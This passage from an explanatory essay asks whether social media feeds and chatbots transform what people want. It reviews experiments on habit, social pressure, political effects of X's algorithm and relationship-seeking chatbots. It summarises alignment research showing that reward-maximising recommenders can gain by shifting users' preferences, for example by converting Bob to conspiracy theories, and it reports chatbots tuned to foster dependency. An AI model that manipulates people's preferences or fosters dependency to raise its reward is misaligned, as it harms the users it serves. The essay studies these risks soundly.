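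Universities also transform people without a review board's approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many say in their mission statements that they hope to change their students. Students enrol without knowing who they will be at graduation. Review boards exist to check research, so Raskin's comparison is strongest for experiments on users and weaker for the product as a whole, which is more like a degree course than a questionnaire.

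Since the episode, courts have provided a different kind of check. Juries in California and New Mexico held Meta and Google liable for making products that hooked and harmed their users, and for not keeping children safe, in cases the Center for Humane Technology discussed in March 2026. Raskin testified in New Mexico as the inventor of infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as you reach the end of a page. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it comes after the harm, whereas a review board decides before anyone takes part.

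### Infinite games and omni-considerate choices

The Center for Humane Technology ends its takeaways with two ways of judging transformative experiences from the point of view of a whole system. One draws on James Carse, who distinguished finite games, which people play to win, from infinite games, which they play to keep playing. The Center advises choosing whatever path lets the game continue.

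That does not settle whose preferences count, and the advice depends heavily on what the game is. If the game is using the platform, the design that keeps Dana chasing followers fits the advice very well. If it is life itself, you should accept Dracula's offer, because an immortal vampire can play for ever. The advice makes more sense if the game is your ability to keep making choices, including the choice to go back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended something similar for big decisions. She thought you could approach them reasonably by making the change less abrupt and keeping a way out, as couples do when they live together before marrying. For a feed, this might mean a trial period, or letting people take their contacts with them when they leave. Both of Dana's selves could accept such a rule without agreeing on how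 to live. But the feed may change Dana so that she no longer wants to leave, and then a way out would do little to help her.

The other suggestion comes from Daniel Schmachtenberger, who calls a choice omni-considerate if it takes everyone's interests into account. The Center describes this as choosing the path that "considers more balance sheets". This fills a gap, since consent and approval concern only the user. Dana's posts also affect her friends and the strangers who follow her, and the political parties in Haugen's account had to deal with a change to Facebook's feed whether or not they liked it. If one design is much worse for other people, that could be enough to reject it, even though Dana would be content with either.

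But adding people does not answer the original question, because the product may change their preferences too. For each person, you would have to decide whether to count what they wanted before or what they want now. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (Sebo and Paul 2021) raises a related problem for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Transformative choices change what people care about in ways they cannot fully anticipate, which limits the plans they can make, both alone and together. You could avoid the problem by filling the balance sheets with things like sleep, health and income, which you can measure without asking anyone what they prefer. But choosing those measures would be a judgement about welfare, which Sunstein thinks is unavoidable in cases like Mary's, and someone would have to decide how many hours of Dana's sleep forty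 thousand followers are worth.

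## Do social media feeds and chatbots change what people want?

Dana and the power her two feeds have over her are invented. The Center for Humane Technology confidently claims that real technology "doesn't just persuade or nudge" people but transforms them. The Center's takeaways cite no experiments, but economists, political scientists and computer scientists have run several that bear on the claim.

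### What would count as evidence

Suppose Dana opens the app fifty times a day, far more than when she joined. She may have come to value the attention of strangers, which is the kind of change the Center has in mind. But she may instead open it out of habit, or because she lacks the self-control to use it less, even though she wants to. Or she may use it only because her friends are there.

You could tell these apart by changing her circumstances. If you pay her to stay off the app for three weeks and she still uses it less after the payments stop, some of her use was habit. If you offer her a way to lock herself out and she takes it, she was using the app more than she wanted to. If she would give it up if everyone she knows did the same, she is under social pressure. A change in what she values should survive all three tests and last.

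The app may also have changed while Dana stayed the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a temporary campaign changed what people watched even after it ended, partly because the recommender had updated itself and kept showing more celebrity-related material. The update cannot explain the whole effect, because people also became more likely to watch what was recommended. That could be because their tastes had changed or because the recommendations now suited them better.

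The depth of a change also matters. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, the commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. In one example, YouTube's recommendations turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. The person's listening changes a lot, but their identity and values, the layers where Paul's core preferences belong, may not. Psychologists have questionnaires about values, but it is hard to think of one for the other half of Paul's definition of transformative experience, the learning that only the experience makes possible.

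### How a click counter can change tastes

A feed can change its users' tastes even if nobody at the company intends it. Suppose a user likes cooking videos and clicks on six a week. The feed could keep showing her cooking videos, or it could show her celebrity feuds, which would bore her for three weeks before she started to care who was winning.

| | Weeks 1 to 3 | Weeks 4 to 10 | Total clicks |
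|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 6 a week | 6 a week | 60 |
| Celebrity feuds | 2 a week | 9 a week | 69 |

Software that adjusts itself to get the most clicks over ten weeks will end up showing the feuds, if it tries them for long enough. It can do this without a concept of taste, and its designers may never look at what happened to this user. The result depends on the period, since the two plans are level at 42 clicks each after seven weeks, and cooking gets more over any shorter period.

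*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gave this logic a mathematical form. Engineers usually model what a person wants as one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. Carroll and his colleagues let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first and scores them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores them at +100. If the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, then over any period longer than two steps its best plan is to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories.

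Scoring everything by what Bob wanted at the start protects him if he disliked conspiracy theories then, but if he already believed them when the system learned his preferences, it will keep feeding them to him. Scoring the system over a shorter period helps in some cases and creates new incentives to influence people in others. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules and found that each either rewarded influence that people may not want or was so cautious that, in many settings, the system could do nothing.

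Carroll's earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), proposes estimating how a recommender would shift users' preferences before its release, and penalising unwanted shifts during training. In simulations, the penalised systems produced preference shifts closer to those defined as safe. More recently, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations whose norms change, rather than a single user, and Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences develop.

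All this shows that a system can have an incentive to change people, provided that people can be changed. In the cooking example, if users whose taste doesn't change keep clicking twice a week, the feuds beat cooking only if they win over more than about 82 per cent of users. If the feed goes back to cooking after three failed weeks, the threshold falls to about 57 per cent. Users can also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who notice their opinions drifting and ignore recommendations for a while to restore their original views. It cites surveys in which users report choosing what they watch strategically. Only experiments can settle how far real people change.

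### Habit and self-control

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested separately for habit and lapses of self-control. They asked about 2,000 American adults to install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, and the group cut 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Some of the use was habit, because the reduction continued after the payments stopped. The group used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and the difference shrank to 12 minutes in the three weeks after that.

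Participants were separately chosen at random to be able to set daily time limits that, in most cases, they could not immediately override. Without being paid to, 78 per cent of them set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits to the end. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Using a model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on the apps, a 31 per cent reduction, if they had no problems with self-control.

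People who pay to be locked out of an app have not come to value spending so much time on it. In that respect the finding counts against transformation, since after years of use they still wanted to use it less. But the participants were already users when the experiment began, so it can't show what they cared about before they joined.

Not everyone feels this way. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that about 42 per cent of participants did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones, and most thought their phones made their lives better. People who are content may still have changed, for the reasons that made Dana's approval such weak evidence, but they may equally have found something they always liked. The brief also warns that overuse does not mean overall harm. In earlier experiments, leaving Facebook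 for four weeks raised measures of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, and leaving Facebook or Instagram for five weeks raised them by only about 0.05.

### The fear of missing out

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) studied social pressure by asking more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Some of the answers could lead to real offers, so students had a reason to be truthful. Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed, but only $39 and $37 if the researchers were also asking every other participant at their university to leave.

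The researchers then asked about switching off all participants' accounts together, including the student's own. Instead of wanting compensation, users would pay an average of $24 to be rid of TikTok and $6 to be rid of Instagram. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would prefer their platform gone from campus, although nearly all of them wanted money to quit on their own.

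The mass switch-off would happen only if two thirds of a university's students signed up, and students thought there was about a 45 per cent chance of that for Instagram. So the prices are partly answers to a hypothetical question. A plainer hypothetical question gave a weaker result for TikTok. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57 per cent of Instagram users. Still, only 5 per cent of respondents said the same of map apps, which suggests that students were not just venting about technology. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished didn't exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which 40 per cent of TikTok users and 76 per cent of Instagram users gave as their main reason.

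A student who uses TikTok but would pay to abolish it has chosen the better of two bad options, because her options got worse when everyone else joined. She hasn't acquired a taste for it. This is a serious complaint against the platforms, but it doesn't require anyone's core preferences to have changed. Pressure could eventually lead to such a change if people join to keep up with friends and later come to care about their follower counts. Someone would have to question the same students repeatedly over several years to find out.

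### Political opinions and the power of feeds

The evidence that feeds influence people has looked weakest in politics. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced some people's algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. This changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Studies of YouTube and Google search found little evidence that their algorithms confine people to content they agree with. A sceptic can reasonably conclude from these results that platforms are much better at holding attention than at changing minds, and that the Center overstates their power.

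Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest an explanation for the null results. Most people in such experiments have used the algorithm for years, so switching it off may come too late to undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, randomly assigned, for about seven weeks. Some had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could also see what happened when the algorithm was switched on.

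Of these 1,206 people, those who moved to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. On an index of all questions about policy and current events, they had moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party allegiance and their feelings towards the other party did not measurably change. The effects seem to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected.

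Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people start following accounts while using the algorithm, and those accounts stay in their chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7 per cent followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8 per cent of those who did not switch.

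This is good evidence that the algorithm can have some effect that remains after it is switched off, but it isn't direct evidence that the new opinions last. The researchers inferred persistence from a different group, who had been using the algorithm before the experiment, rather than switching it on for one group, switching it off again and questioning the same people later. The groups may differ in ways that nobody measured. For example, people who bother to choose a chronological feed may care more about being in control. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the difference between the groups.

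Even if the changes in opinion last, they fall well short of what Paul means by a transformative experience. You can change your mind about an investigation because you read different news about it and still care about the same things. Party allegiance, which is closer to people's sense of who they are, did not change.

The Center could answer that seven weeks is a short time, and that its claim is about societies as well as individuals. An experiment compares people who get a treatment with people who don't, but both groups live in the same society. If social media has made follower counts a mark of status everywhere, the control group has changed too, and the comparison won't show it. Leaving a platform can also have more effect than switching feeds. In a 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook became less politically polarised. These are fair reasons not to treat the null results as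 proof that platforms have little influence. But they aren't evidence of transformation, and a change that has happened to everybody is very hard to attribute to one cause.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

A chatbot can respond to one person for weeks, so it might change people more than a feed does. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial with ChatGPT that measured loneliness, socialising, problematic use and emotional dependence, including distress at being separated from the chatbot. People who spent longer talking to it were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that the trial had no control group, so changes over the month might have happened anyway. Loneliness may also lead people to talk to chatbots for longer.

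Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal activity of one language model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed feelings and expressed interest in getting closer to the user, while the least was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later.

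The researchers found that, on average, liking and wanting diverged, as they do when a gambler craves the next bet but enjoys it less. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. They were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Feelings of being understood declined, and a month of warm conversation did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

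About 45 per cent of people came to like and want their chatbot more, while 23 per cent wanted it more but liked it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. Not all of these cases were due to warmth. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more person would show this pattern, a difference of about four percentage points. When people also discussed personal matters instead of politics, the figure was one in 11. The effects were strongest at moderate warmth, because the most effusive version put people off. Typical models released in 2025 were already over halfway to that level.

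Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the Center's claim, because using the product made people want more of it. But the increase was small, and no one checked whether it lasted after the trial. The result also differs from the vampire's case, because the vampire loves its new life. Someone who wants a chatbot more while enjoying it less can complain by her own standards, like the people who paid to be locked out of their apps.

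The trial also changed people's beliefs. Those with the relationship-seeking versions moved 14 points towards seeing their chatbot as a friend instead of a tool, and 5 points towards believing that AI is really conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on the belief about consciousness a month later. A belief about machines could lead to a core preference, though it is not one itself. Someone who decides that her chatbot has feelings may start to care what happens to it, and rearrange other parts of her life accordingly.
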